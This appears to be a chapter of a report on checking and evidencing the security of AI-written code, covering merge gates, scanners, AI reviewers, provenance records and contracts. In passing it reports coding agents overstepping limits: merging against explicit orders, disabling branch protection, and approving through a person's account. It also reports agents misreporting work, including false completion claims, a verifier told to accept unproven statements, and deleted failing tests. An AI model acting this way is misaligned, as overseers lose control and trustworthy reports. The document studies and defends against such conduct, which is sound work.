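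A proof could replace only some of the tests for the download function. A verifier could prove that the function never opens a path whose text leads outside /srv/reports. But whether a file in that folder is a link to /etc/passwd depends on what is on the disk when the function runs, so the team would still have to test the function with a real link.

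## What should be checked before AI-written code is merged?

Tests and proofs protect a product only if something keeps out the code that fails them. On platforms such as GitHub, a developer or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, and the review gate blocks it until every required check has passed. Fast, cheap checks usually come first, so that people spend their time only on changes that have already passed them:

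| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret scan | Passwords and access keys left in the code | Secrets with no recognisable format |
| 2. Dependency scan | Outside packages with published vulnerabilities | Flaws that nobody has reported yet |
| 3. Static analysis | Known patterns of insecure code | Most missing checks, and rules specific to the application |
| 4. Security tests | The attacks and forbidden actions that the tests try | Cases that nobody wrote a test for |
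| 5. AI reviewer | Errors of logic, including some that no scanner rule describes | Flaws that depend on distant code or unwritten rules |
| 6. Human review of risky changes | Wrong or missing requirements | Details in long changes |

The secret scan comes first because Git, the usual system for storing code, keeps old versions. Deleting a leaked key in a later change leaves it in the history, so its owner has to replace it. The dependency scan matters more when agents can add packages themselves, as they did in Andročec's experiment.

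### Static analysis

Static analysis tools, such as Semgrep and CodeQL, are the pattern searches described earlier. In the study that compared both tools with human verdicts, Firouzi and Ghafari also measured how many vulnerable samples each tool flagged and how many of its warnings were right:

| Tool | Vulnerable samples flagged | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
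| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Both tools on the same sample | 30% | 76% |

(These rates differ slightly from the error rates given earlier, which follow from the study's overall agreement figures.) A warning from both tools is more reliable than a warning from one, but a gate that blocked only samples flagged by both would let 70% of the vulnerable ones through.

Such tools miss some kinds of flaw almost completely. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran six tools on 90 AI-written programs, each with a flaw that a solver had found an input to trigger. Most of the flaws were integer overflows like the one in the earlier message-length example, where a huge number of items makes the program reserve too little memory. The tools missed the flaw in 88 programs and flagged the other two for an unrelated reason. This result applies to a narrow class of flaw, and the solver treated the number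 of items as unlimited, although other code in a real product might limit it. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company behind a competing tool.

Teams can reduce false alarms by adapting the rules to their own code. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes changes to CodeQL's Java rules that removed 81.8% of the false alarms the researchers had reviewed. Across the full set of results, the changed rules produced 15.8% fewer reports and still detected seven of the eight real flaws. The missed flaw is a reason to test adapted rules on known vulnerable code before relying on them.

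### Two checks can miss the same flaws

Suppose that one check misses 20% of flaws and another misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the share that both miss is

*0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%.*

If the checks tend to miss the same flaws, as many as 20% of flaws can get past both. At 20%, the weaker check adds nothing, because it misses every flaw that the better one misses.

Firouzi and Ghafari reported that Semgrep missed 46% of the vulnerable samples and CodeQL missed 66%. Both tools flagged the same 30% of the vulnerable samples, so together they found 54 + 34 − 30 = 58%. Adding CodeQL to Semgrep therefore reduced the missed share only from 46% to 42%. If the tools' errors had been independent, the two together would have missed 0.46 × 0.66, or 30%.

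Both tools search the source code for known patterns, which probably explains much of the overlap. A test that sends a real request misses problems for different reasons, so it is more likely to catch what the tools miss. Similarly, an AI reviewer built on the model that wrote the code may share that model's misunderstanding and miss the resulting error.

### What an AI reviewer finds

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how well AI reviewers find bugs of all kinds. They collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and developers had found the other half later. The agents did not know that there was a bug. The best one, Claude Opus 5 in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, achieved these results with its five highest-ranked comments:

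| Known bugs | Human reviewers | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 caught before the merge | 100% | 79.6% |
| 500 found after the merge | 0% | 64.2% |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 71.9% |

The 50% for people results from how the researchers built the benchmark, so it doesn't measure how good reviewers are in general. The agent found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human review had let through, and it missed a fifth of those that people had caught. Together, people and the agent would find 50% + 50% × 64.2%, or 82.1%, of the bugs in the benchmark. They would probably find a smaller share of all bugs, since the benchmark contains only those that somebody eventually found.

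A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. The best detection rate rose from 47.7% in February 2026 to 71.9% in July. A year earlier, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's reviewer often missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting and commented mainly on minor issues such as style and spelling.

Agents did worse on large changes, on changes that mixed several kinds of file, and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. On 800 changes from two large company code bases, detection fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. Agents also accepted the author's statements about the code, and seldom tested them because they ran code in only 8% of their steps. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the change's description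 both stated what the code was meant to do.

For security flaws, whether the reviewer blocks a change is an incomplete measure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, also checked whether the review named the flaw that made the change unsafe. They compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with their own system, PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model:

| | CodeRabbit | PRGuard |
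|---|---|---|
| Blocked the vulnerable change | 24 of 31 | 22 of 31 |
| Named the real flaw | 16 of 31 | 22 of 31 |
| *Changes that lacked a necessary check:* | | |
| Blocked the change | 9 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Named the real flaw | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

In one case, a program accepted an identifier from the user and loaded saved work without checking which project it belonged to. A reviewer blocked the change for a different reason, which was how a page displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only the reported problem would have left other projects' data exposed.

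CodeRabbit identified none of the seven flaws whose evidence was outside the changed files. CodeQL found none of the target flaws, although its rules covered 21 of the 31 cases. The comparison may favour PRGuard, because a version of PRGuard running on another model originally discovered 12 of the 31 flaws.

Models also find many flaws in their own code when asked to review it. The models Blain and Noiseux tested recognised 70 of 89 vulnerable programs. However, the researchers showed them only vulnerable code, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

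An AI review that finds no flaws is weaker evidence that code is secure than a confirmed flaw is that it is insecure. Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that an AI checker works within a fixed budget and often misses a flaw because it never reached the unusual conditions that trigger it. An attacker may have a stronger model or more time. Newer models may also expose flaws in code that passed an earlier review, so a team has reason to review old code again with them.

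### Most warnings can be false

Suppose that a team receives 1,000 changes, of which 50 are vulnerable. A check detects 80% of the vulnerable changes and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not vulnerable | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings (30%) are correct, because harmless changes outnumber vulnerable ones 19 to 1. The check is still useful because it reduces the vulnerable share from 5% of all changes to 1.2% of those that pass (10 of 865). If only ten of the 1,000 changes were vulnerable, the same check would produce eight true warnings and 99 false ones.

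A false-alarm rate of 10% is realistic for an AI reviewer. When Chen and colleagues gave PRGuard 50 changes whose flaw had been repaired, it blocked four or five of them, depending on the model. CodeRabbit blocked none of six, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%, by the formula for clean runs in an earlier section. Semgrep wrongly flagged about 30% of the secure samples in Firouzi and Ghafari's study. At that rate, Semgrep would produce about 27 true warnings and almost 300 false ones in the example.

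Developers who see mostly false warnings soon stop reading them. A team can therefore block a merge automatically when a reliable check fails, such as a security test that someone has confirmed fails on vulnerable code and passes on the repaired version. When a less reliable check raises a warning, the team can send the change to a human reviewer instead. If the warning is false, the reviewer needs to record why, so that nobody has to investigate it again at the next change.

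### Why a written instruction is not a gate

Developers can use a context file such as AGENTS.md to instruct an agent to run the security tests before it finishes, but nothing enforces that instruction. A merge gate runs the tests itself, whatever the agent did or reported.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often agents follow context files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex from 268 projects, and worked in four steps:

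1. A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions. Of these, 6,552 were explicit, asked for a concrete action and would leave a trace in the changed files. "Run the linter" was excluded, because the files don't show whether the agent ran it.
2. For each remaining instruction, another model wrote ten scripts to check compliance and ten pairs of examples, one that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers kept a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another script largely agreed with it.
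3. One of the researchers examined 94 of the accepted scripts. Only 67 of them (71.3%) checked what the instruction required.
4. The researchers ran the scripts on every commit that changed a relevant type of file.

| | All instructions | Security instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, actionable and checkable | 6,552 | 99 |
| Turned into a script | 4,123 (62.9%) | 48 (48.5%) |
| Checked on at least one commit | 2,053 | 18 |
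| Mean compliance | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| Median compliance | 100% | 98.7% |

Mean compliance was 59.8% but the median was 100%, because compliance was mostly all or nothing. For 54.4% of the instructions, agents complied in every commit checked, and for 37.3% they complied in none. Compliance with the remaining 8.3% averaged about 65%. A team that checks three of its rules and finds that the agent follows them all therefore still knows little about whether it will follow a fourth.

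Small samples explain part of this split. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their compliance could only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still had compliance of 0% or 100%. If agents had followed each of these instructions at random 60% of the time, at most 9% (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) would have had compliance of 0% or 100%.

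Faulty scripts could also create such a split. Many accepted scripts reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check. Others treated an example from the context file as the rule, and so could fail code that followed the real rule. The study also did not compare these agents with ones that never saw the instruction, so some of the compliance may have happened without it. The figures in the last column are rough because the study checked only 18 security instructions.

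Teams should turn important instructions into checks that code must pass before it is merged. The lower success rate for security instructions suggests that these are harder to turn into checks, although they matter most, and a person has to verify each script. For the rule that a manager may not change another person's booking, a security test is better than a script that inspects files, because it checks what the service does.

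Written instructions alone may not stop an agent from merging code. In *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), the technical lead of Bashi AI, a startup that builds credit-analysis software, describes an agent that merged two pull requests despite explicit orders to do research and take no action. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, of which 35 existed only as instructions and three were fully enforced by a technical mechanism.

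### Who may change the gate

An agent that can edit or disable the checks can merge code that would fail them. At Bashi AI, agents used the technical lead's GitHub account, which had permission to change the main branch's protection settings. A script once set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later.

From 3 October 2026 the protection stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main branch (excluding automatic package updates) had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. But 71 of them (27%) rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the lead's account. Some of these approvals passed on a decision by the lead, but others were the agent's own, so a rule that requires a second account doesn't guarantee that a second person approved the merge. Nobody had recorded which approvals were which.

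Manji proposes giving each agent role its own account, counting only approvals from a list of named people, and letting only people change the protection settings. The company had not yet tested these measures. The protection should cover the test files, scanner rules and context files, since changing any of them can weaken later checks.

The gate must also check the exact version that will be merged. In the last weeks of the study, GitHub cancelled approvals on a quarter of the pull requests because a later commit had replaced the approved version. A merge script recorded four changes as passing their tests, although the tests had failed on three and had not started on the fourth. The script had read a summary of all checks instead of the result of the required one.

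Reviewers can also weaken the merge check by approving code that still needs a fix. One engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", but GitHub has no conditional approval, so it counted both as ordinary approvals. The changes were merged through the lead's account before anyone had met the condition. A reviewer who wants something fixed first has to request changes instead of approving.

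### Exceptions that expire

Every gate needs a way to make exceptions. An urgent fix may have to go out before a slow check finishes, or a package may have a known vulnerability and no fixed version. Without an official procedure, people will switch the gate off, and it may stay off. Just before and during a security emergency at Bashi AI, agents made 17 merges with part of the protection disabled. Thirteen of them later received approval, and four never did.

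NIST's draft framework already suggests a procedure for exceptions, with periodic reviews. For the booking service, an exception could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What it allows | One known vulnerability in the package that creates PDF receipts |
| Reason | No repaired version exists |
| Temporary protection | The service creates PDFs only from its own templates, never from uploaded files |
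| Approved by | The product's owner and a security engineer, neither of whom wrote the change |
| Expires | After 30 days, or when a repaired version appears |

The exception should cover one finding, so that the scan still blocks other vulnerable packages. When it expires, the gate should block the next merge until somebody fixes the problem or approves a new exception. A reminder alone is only another written instruction. An agent can draft the exception request but should not be able to approve it or extend its expiry date.

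### Can people keep up?

A common objection to human review is that reviewers can't keep up with the volume of AI-written code. Chen and colleagues quote figures showing that GitHub's monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that AI-written changes add to reviewers' workload because there are more of them, they are larger, and the developers submitting them often take too little care. Developers who used AI reviewers did not report less difficulty keeping up.

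Human reviewers also miss bugs, which is another reason not to rely on people to read everything. The best agent in Yang and colleagues' benchmark found 64% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, and people were worse than agents at spotting severe bugs. One engineer at Bashi AI usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is the list of changed lines) and let agents draft the reviews.

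But the same benchmark doesn't support removing human reviewers altogether. The agent missed a fifth of the bugs people had caught, and agents did much worse on private company code. Yang and colleagues conclude that current agents can replace human review only for small changes with minor consequences. An agent also can't determine what a rule is if nobody has written it down.

The depth of review can therefore follow the risk of the change:

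| Risk | Examples in the booking service | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help texts, colours | Automatic checks and an AI reviewer |
| Medium | A new filter in the court search | The same, and a person reads the summary and any warnings |
| High | Logins, permissions, payments, new packages, the gate itself | The same, and a person who knows that part reads the code and tries to break the rule |

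A program can assign the level based on which files a change touches, but the level will sometimes be wrong. For example, the Home Assistant feature described earlier did not touch the login code, yet it could expose private data. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to raise the level but not lower it. Splitting large changes also helps, because both people and agents review small changes better.

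In the earlier example, reading all 1,000 changes at half an hour each would take 500 hours. Reading only the 135 flagged changes and another 100 that touch high-risk parts would take about 118 hours, but some of the ten vulnerable changes that the check missed would then reach the main branch unread. If half of those ten touch high-risk parts, people will read five of them, though they may not notice the flaws.

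Both engineers at Bashi AI said their reviews were useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or extreme values. They found little value in confirming what the automatic checks had already shown. One ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the build system. These are the views of two people answering their manager's questions, but they fit the evidence on overlapping errors, because a person who only rereads the agent's findings will tend to miss what the agent missed.

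*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of developers' published opinions, suggests that shallow reviews leave people with a poorer understanding of the code, which makes their later reviews worse. A team can limit this by having people read a random sample of low-risk changes in full, which also shows how many flaws the automatic checks let through. For a more direct measurement, Yang and colleagues recommend that teams collect past bugs from their own projects and test their reviewers on the changes that introduced them, repeating the test whenever the model changes.

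## What evidence can show that a requirement was met?

A merge gate controls whether a change may enter the product. Months later, an auditor or a customer may ask about the basis for accepting that change. TODO Group (2026), a network of companies' open-source offices, lists typical questions: did a person or a model write the code, which checks ran before the team accepted it, who approved it, and can an outsider inspect the evidence?

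An outsider can't check the code by asking the agent to write it again, because the same prompt may produce different code. But they can examine the code that exists and, with the right access, rerun the checks on it. The kinds of evidence differ in how far this is possible:

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it shows | How it can mislead | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own statement | The agent | What the agent reported | The agent may report work it didn't do | No |
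| Requirement identifiers in code comments | The agent | Which requirement the agent connected with which code | The code next to the comment may be wrong or never run | Only the search for the comments |
| Scan report | A scanner that the team runs | Which of the scanner's rules the code matches | The rules don't cover most missing checks | Yes, with the code and the same scanner version |
| Test results | The build system | The tested cases gave the expected results | Nobody tested the case that matters, or somebody weakened a test | Yes, with the code, the tests and the environment |
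| Proof | An engineer or agent writes it, and a verifier checks it | The code meets its specification for every input covered | The specification may be wrong or too weak | Yes, by running the verifier again |
| Outside penetration test | Independent testers | Which attacks succeeded in the time available | The testers may have had little time or a narrow task | Partly, since other testers will try other attacks |
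| Component list | A build tool | Which outside packages the software contains | The list may be incomplete and doesn't show how the program uses them | Partly, by analysing the finished software |
| Signed provenance | The build platform | Which source and process produced a file | The source may be insecure, or an attacker may have run code during the build | Anyone can check the signature, but not every build can be repeated exactly |

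The agent's own statement is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. In experiments described earlier, one agent said it had finished a library that it had not delivered, and another reported a successful proof after telling the verifier to accept statements without proof. The system for recording agents' work proposed in *Soei* (2026) therefore stores an agent's claim to have completed a task separately from the proof.

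Component lists and provenance identify the software to which the other evidence applies, although they provide little evidence of whether the code meets a requirement. A test report is of little use to a customer who can't tell whether the tested version is the one they received.

### The share of requirements that the code satisfies

Farinha proposes measuring conformance, which for a given task is

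*applicable requirements that the code satisfies ÷ all applicable requirements,*

with a recorded link from each requirement to the code that implements it.

Suppose that ten requirements apply to a new cancellation page for the booking service, but the agent received only eight of them:

| Requirements | Number |
|---|---|
| Given to the agent, and satisfied | 6 |
| Given to the agent, but the evidence is inconclusive | 2 |
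| Not given to the agent, and violated | 2 |

Conformance is between 60% (6 of 10 requirements) and 80% (8 of 10). A team that doesn't count missing evidence as compliance would report 60% and list the two open requirements.

The conformance percentage depends on who decides which requirements apply. If the team reclassifies the two violated requirements as "not applicable", conformance rises to at least 6/8, or 75%, although the code hasn't changed. An auditor therefore needs the reason for every exclusion as well as the percentage.

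The measure also gives every requirement the same weight. A page that meets nine of ten requirements has 90% conformance even if the one it fails is that players can't cancel each other's bookings. Conformance is useful for comparing agents or following a project over time. To accept a release, a team also needs a list of requirements that must all be met.

### Requirement identifiers in code comments

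Agents can supply some of the links between code and requirements themselves. In Farinha's main BaxBench run, the model wrote 28 files after receiving the requirements, and 27 of them had comments citing requirement identifiers, with 468 citations in all. Only four of these citations named an identifier that the model had not received.

Farinha then compared some of the citations with the code. Fifteen identifiers each corresponded to a single control that a text search could find. These identifiers were cited 202 times, and 192 of those citations (95%) were in files that contained the control. Farinha did not check the other 266 citations.

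The text search shows that a control is present in the file, not that it works. In an earlier study, agents wrote code to limit how many requests a user could send but never connected it to the application. A text search would have counted that limit as present. Some controls were also so common that a match is weak evidence. For example, 25 of the 28 files had a general error handler, so a comment citing the error-handling requirement would usually match wherever the model put it.

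A citation can still help a reviewer because it records how the agent interpreted a requirement. In the Fibonacci function described earlier, the agent chose a limit of 100,000 and, in a comment beside it, cited a requirement about failing in a controlled way. A reviewer can read that requirement and consider whether the agent interpreted it correctly.

Comments can also influence whoever judges the code. In 2 of 371 security verdicts, the language model that judged Farinha's DualGauge tests justified a pass by citing a requirement identifier found in a code comment. This was rare, but an agent rewarded for passing would have a reason to add such comments whether or not the code met the requirements.

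Farinha plans a further study to measure whether the code satisfies the requirements. For each task, the study will fix a set of applicable requirements from published standards and record which ones the model received, cited and satisfied. Third-party tools will check the cases that pattern matching can settle. Experts who do not know how the model received its requirements will judge the rest with a checklist.

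The study will report conformance and the share of applicable requirements that reached the model, which is 80% in the cancellation example. Together they separate requirements that the model never saw from those it failed to implement. Shiftleft's *AppSec Core Ontology Research v1.0.1* (2026), a research archive from Farinha's company, listed the registered design in April, before the BaxBench experiments. This makes it harder to adjust the measure to suit the results.

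Farinha still has to build the scoring system. One practical difficulty is keeping the experts blinded, because code written with the requirements often cites them in comments (in 42 of 59 files on DualGauge, for example). Unless somebody removes these comments first, they would reveal which code was written with the requirements.

### How in-toto and SLSA record a build

The in-toto Attestation Framework specifies a format for verifiable claims about how people and machines produce software. An attestation has four parts:

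| Part | What it contains | Example for the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The item that the claim is about, with its digest | The release file and its digest |
| Predicate type | The kind of claim and the version of its format | Test result, version 0.1 |
| Predicate | The claim itself | "Passed", with the names of the 81 access tests |
| Envelope | A signature that covers the other three parts | The build system's signature |

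A digest is a short code calculated from a file's content. Changing even one character of the file changes the digest, so a customer can calculate the digest of the file they received and compare it with the one in the attestation.

According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, a test-result predicate has fields for the overall result, the configuration, a web address, and the tests that passed, failed or gave warnings. It has no field for the requirement that a test checks, so a team has to record that another way, for example by putting the requirement's identifier in the test's name. Documentation from Xygeni, a security company, lists other predicate types, including one for vulnerability scans that records the scanner, the databases it used and the time of the scan.

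A valid signature also shows that nobody has changed the statement since the signer produced it. But as Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*, it doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact. A team could run the access tests ten times, see them fail nine times, and sign only the passing result.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") specifies what a build record must contain and how far a customer can trust it. The current version is 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November 2025. According to VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a provenance statement records the type of build, its parameters and its dependencies in one part, and the builder and the particular run in another. SLSA defines three build levels above zero:

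| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the package was built exists | Against mistakes, since the record is trivial to forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Against changes after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Against interference during the build |

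Even the highest level doesn't show that the software is secure. According to the specification, SLSA doesn't show customers whether developers followed secure coding practices. The first version of the download function, with its path traversal flaw, could have perfect L3 provenance. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a 2026 proposal, uses SLSA records, in-toto statements and component lists as evidence, but doesn't automatically treat any of them as proof that software satisfies a requirement.

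Version 1.2 adds a Source Track, which covers how each version of the source code was produced, including whether it went through the project's required review. A verifier can also state that two trusted persons reviewed the source. This statement depends on knowing who used each account. At Bashi AI, the startup described in the previous section, agents approved changes through the technical lead's account, and a platform that identifies reviewers only by account would have recorded these as approvals by a person.

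Few customers have time to check every record. SLSA therefore defines a verification summary, in which a verifier compares the records with a written policy and signs a result of "passed" or "failed". The summary names the verifier and the policy and gives the policy's digest. This saves the customer work but requires them to trust the verifier. The customer also has to read the policy, because "passed" means only that the software met that policy's rules.

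Build records don't normally show which agent wrote the code. Kainan and Hershman of JFrog, which sells tools for storing and releasing software, propose recording this in a statement about each commit. The statement lists the models, tools and logs of each agent session, with digests of the logs, and names an accountable person and any human reviewers. They describe the design but don't report any use of it.

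OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that TODO Group describes, also links the record to acceptance tests. It turns a request into a specification with criteria that a program can check, writes the code, runs the checks and signs the record only if the code passes. A set number of people must approve the change as well. Their approval matters because the system writes both the criteria and the code, so the signature may confirm only that the code passed the wrong tests.

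### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. All carried valid provenance. SLSA (2026) describes how this happened:

1. The attackers proposed a change from their own copy of the project. A badly configured workflow ran their code with the trust given to the project itself.
2. Their code altered a shared cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
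3. The official release process loaded the altered cache, which ran the attackers' code. That code read a login token from the machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

The provenance accurately named the expected project, workflow and build service, so a customer who accepted packages only from that builder would have accepted these too.

Several reports said that the packages had Build L3 provenance, but the build platform met only L2. L3 requires the platform to stop a build from altering another build's cache or obtaining the signing credentials, so meeting it would have blocked this route. Meeting L3 wouldn't have corrected the badly configured workflow, which SLSA doesn't cover.

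Other evidence pointed to the attack. Both release runs failed because a test step had found a problem, but the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. An alert for any package published by a failed run could have revealed the attack within minutes. Customers who used packages rebuilt by an independent party would also have avoided the altered cache. If a build always produces identical files from the same source, comparing the published package with the rebuilt one exposes this kind of tampering, but not a flaw in the source, which both would contain.

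### The fields of an evidence record

A test result is useful to an outsider only with enough context to interpret it. A record for the rule that a manager may not change another person's booking could look like this:

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and version | REQ-BOOK-004, version 2 | The test may check an old rule |
| Code version | The digest of the commit | The result may date from before the last change |
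| Test and tool versions | The digest of the test file, and the version of the test program | Somebody may have weakened the test |
| Environment | Local test server and database, with no gateway in front | Readers may assume that the result applies to the live system |
| Result | Passed in three of three runs, with the time and a link to the full log | Nobody can distinguish a reliable pass from a lucky one |
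| Exceptions | None for this requirement | A known problem may look like an oversight, or stay hidden |
| Signer | The build system, with a key that the agent can't use | The agent could write its own results |

*Assay* (2026), which proposes a system for linking claims about code to the exact code they depend on, lists ways that evidence from tests can fail. A result may be older than the latest edit. Tests may cover the edited part but not the parts that depend on it. An agent may run a command that only looks like a test, or delete a test that fails. Recording digests of the code and the test file reveals outdated results and deleted tests, provided that somebody compares the digests with the current versions. Finding the dependent parts requires analysing the code, and recognising a fake test command requires checking what it does.

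VNVSPEC, Arief and colleagues' tool for machine-readable requirements, automates some of this comparison. It compares reports from different versions and treats lost evidence as a regression. It also records the method behind each result, so an auditor can see whether the evidence for a requirement is, for example, a proof or a test on a sample of inputs.

A check of a requirement needs a third possible result besides "passed" and "failed". In one of Arief and colleagues' examples, a tool tries to prove that a limit holds for every small change to an image. If the proof fails, the limit may still hold, because the tool's estimates are not always tight enough to prove it. VNVSPEC therefore records the requirement as inconclusive, and counts it as failed only if an actual input breaks the limit.

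### An audit log that others can replay

When an agent carries out a security audit, its final report is only a statement by the agent unless readers can trace how it reached its conclusions. The system that dos Santos Filho (2026) describes in *ESAA-Security* divides an audit into 26 tasks with 95 checks in 16 areas, such as authorization, file uploads and cryptography. It keeps the results in a log to which the system can only add entries:

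1. An agent claims a task before it starts work.
2. It submits its results in a fixed format. Each finding names the check, its outcome, the severity, the code that serves as evidence, an explanation and a remedy.
3. An ordinary program, not a language model, checks the format and whether the agent may submit this result now. It rejects anything that breaks the rules.
4. The program adds accepted results to the log and calculates the current state of the audit from the log alone.

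A finished task can't be reopened, so any correction needs a new entry. An outsider can replay the log, recalculate the state and compare its digest with the published one. If somebody has removed a finding from the report, the digests won't match. The outsider also needs a trustworthy copy of the original digest, because someone who controls the whole system could rewrite the log and calculate a new digest.

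Replaying the log reproduces the report without repeating the agent's examination of the code. If the agent overlooks the missing permission check in the booking service and records "passed" for authorization, every replay will produce the same wrong report, with a matching digest. Dos Santos Filho says that the system doesn't certify software, replace penetration testing or prove that vulnerabilities are absent. Weak checks would also produce a weak audit, even if it is well documented.

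The paper proposes testing the system on at least two projects against a plain request to a model and against a checklist alone, but it reports no results. So it is unknown whether the structure helps agents find more flaws. The structure's clearer benefit is that an outsider can see which of the 95 checks the agent recorded and choose some to repeat.

### An assurance case for the booking rule

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim to its evidence and states why the evidence supports it. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, and VNVSPEC can produce these diagrams from its records. *Assay* describes the same idea in terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The evidence is called the grounds, the reason it applies to this version of the code is the warrant, and an objection is a rebuttal. If the code changes, the warrant lapses until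 somebody renews it.

Take this claim about the court-booking service: *in the version running today, nobody can read, change or cancel a booking unless the owner's table of cases allows it.* It depends on five steps, and a doubter can attack each one:

| Step | Evidence | A doubter's attack | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table states the right rules | The owner's signed approval | The owner approved it before the club added coaches | Require new approval whenever a role changes |
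| The code follows the table | All 81 access tests pass, and they fail when somebody deletes the permission check | The agent could have edited the tests | Compare the test file's digest with the approved version |
| Every route to a booking uses the permission check | A reviewer's list of pages, searches and exports, with tests for each | An agent added a calendar feed after the review | Generate the list from the code at every build |
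| The running program comes from the tested code | Signed provenance with matching digests | An attacker interfered with the build, as at TanStack | Use an isolated build platform or an independent rebuild |
| The live settings don't bypass the check | A penetration test of the live system | Somebody changed the firewall the next day | Repeat a short outside test every day |

All five steps have to be right, so strong evidence for one can't make up for a gap in another. Suppose that a reader is 95% confident in each step. If the steps could fail independently, the reader's confidence in all five would be

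*0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77%.*

Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 75%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95%, if they always do.

The third step is probably the weakest. The tests can show that each listed route is safe, but not that the list is complete, and agents can add routes faster than people review them. Generating the list from the code helps with ordinary pages, but might miss a background job that emails bookings to a manager. If the doubter finds such a job, the claim may still be true, because the job may check permissions correctly. But the argument no longer supports the claim until the team tests the job and records the result.

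## How can buyers, employers and regulators require that evidence?

A doubter can examine the steps of an assurance case only if somebody has to hand over the evidence. Employers can demand it from their developers, customers from their suppliers, and governments from any company that sells in their territory. The five usual ways of doing this differ in who pays, who checks and what follows a false statement:

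| Way to require evidence | Who bears the cost | Who checks | What follows a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal merge policy | The employer | The build system and the reviewers | The employer disciplines the person responsible or withdraws an agent's permissions |
| Contract term | The supplier, who may pass it on in the price | The buyer, or a tester whom the buyer appoints | Repair, damages or the end of the contract |
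| Supplier's signed declaration | The supplier | Often nobody, until something goes wrong | A claim for damages; a knowingly false statement to a US federal agency can also be a crime |
| Outside assessment | Usually the supplier | The assessor | The supplier loses the certificate |
| Legal duty | The manufacturer, and the public for enforcement | A government authority | Fines, or the removal of the product from the market |

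A merge policy costs little once a company has a review gate, but customers can't see whether the company follows it. A signed declaration is cheap for everyone but gives the weakest assurance, because a supplier who misunderstood the access rules can sign it in good faith. An outside assessor is more independent, but has a commercial reason to be lenient if the supplier chooses and pays them. A buyer can combine these methods in a contract that requires a declaration and gives the buyer the right to check it.

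### A model clause for AI-written code

Suppose that the national chain of tennis clubs buys its court-booking service from an outside supplier. The contract could contain a clause like this, which a lawyer would have to adapt to the governing law:

> 1. Standard. The Software shall meet every applicable requirement of OWASP ASVS 5.0.0, Level 2, and the access rules in Schedule A, whether a person or an AI system wrote the code. The Supplier shall give a reason for each requirement it considers inapplicable.
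> 2. Held-out tests. The Buyer's tester shall write security tests for these requirements. The Supplier shall not give these tests to any person or AI system that writes the Software. When a test fails, the tester shall tell the Supplier which requirement failed but not the test input. The tester shall keep a third of the tests unused until final acceptance.
> 3. Evidence. With each release, the Supplier shall deliver a record of the checks for each requirement, a component list and signed provenance. The Supplier shall state which coding agents changed the code and name a person who is responsible for each change.
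> 4. Repeat checks. For two years after a release, the Buyer or an independent tester may repeat any recorded check, and the Supplier shall provide the code, tests and environment for it. If the result contradicts the record, the Supplier shall repair the fault and pay for the repeat. If the Supplier knowingly delivered a false record, the Buyer may end the contract and claim its losses.
> 5. Exceptions. An exception covers one requirement, needs the Buyer's written approval and expires after 30 days. If by then the Supplier has neither met the requirement nor obtained a new exception, the Buyer may refuse further releases and withhold payment.

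Part 1 names the version of the ASVS because its numbering can change. Schedule A contains the owner's table of cases, which no public standard could supply. The clause also covers human-written code, because otherwise a supplier could avoid it by denying that an agent wrote the code, and the buyer could rarely disprove that.

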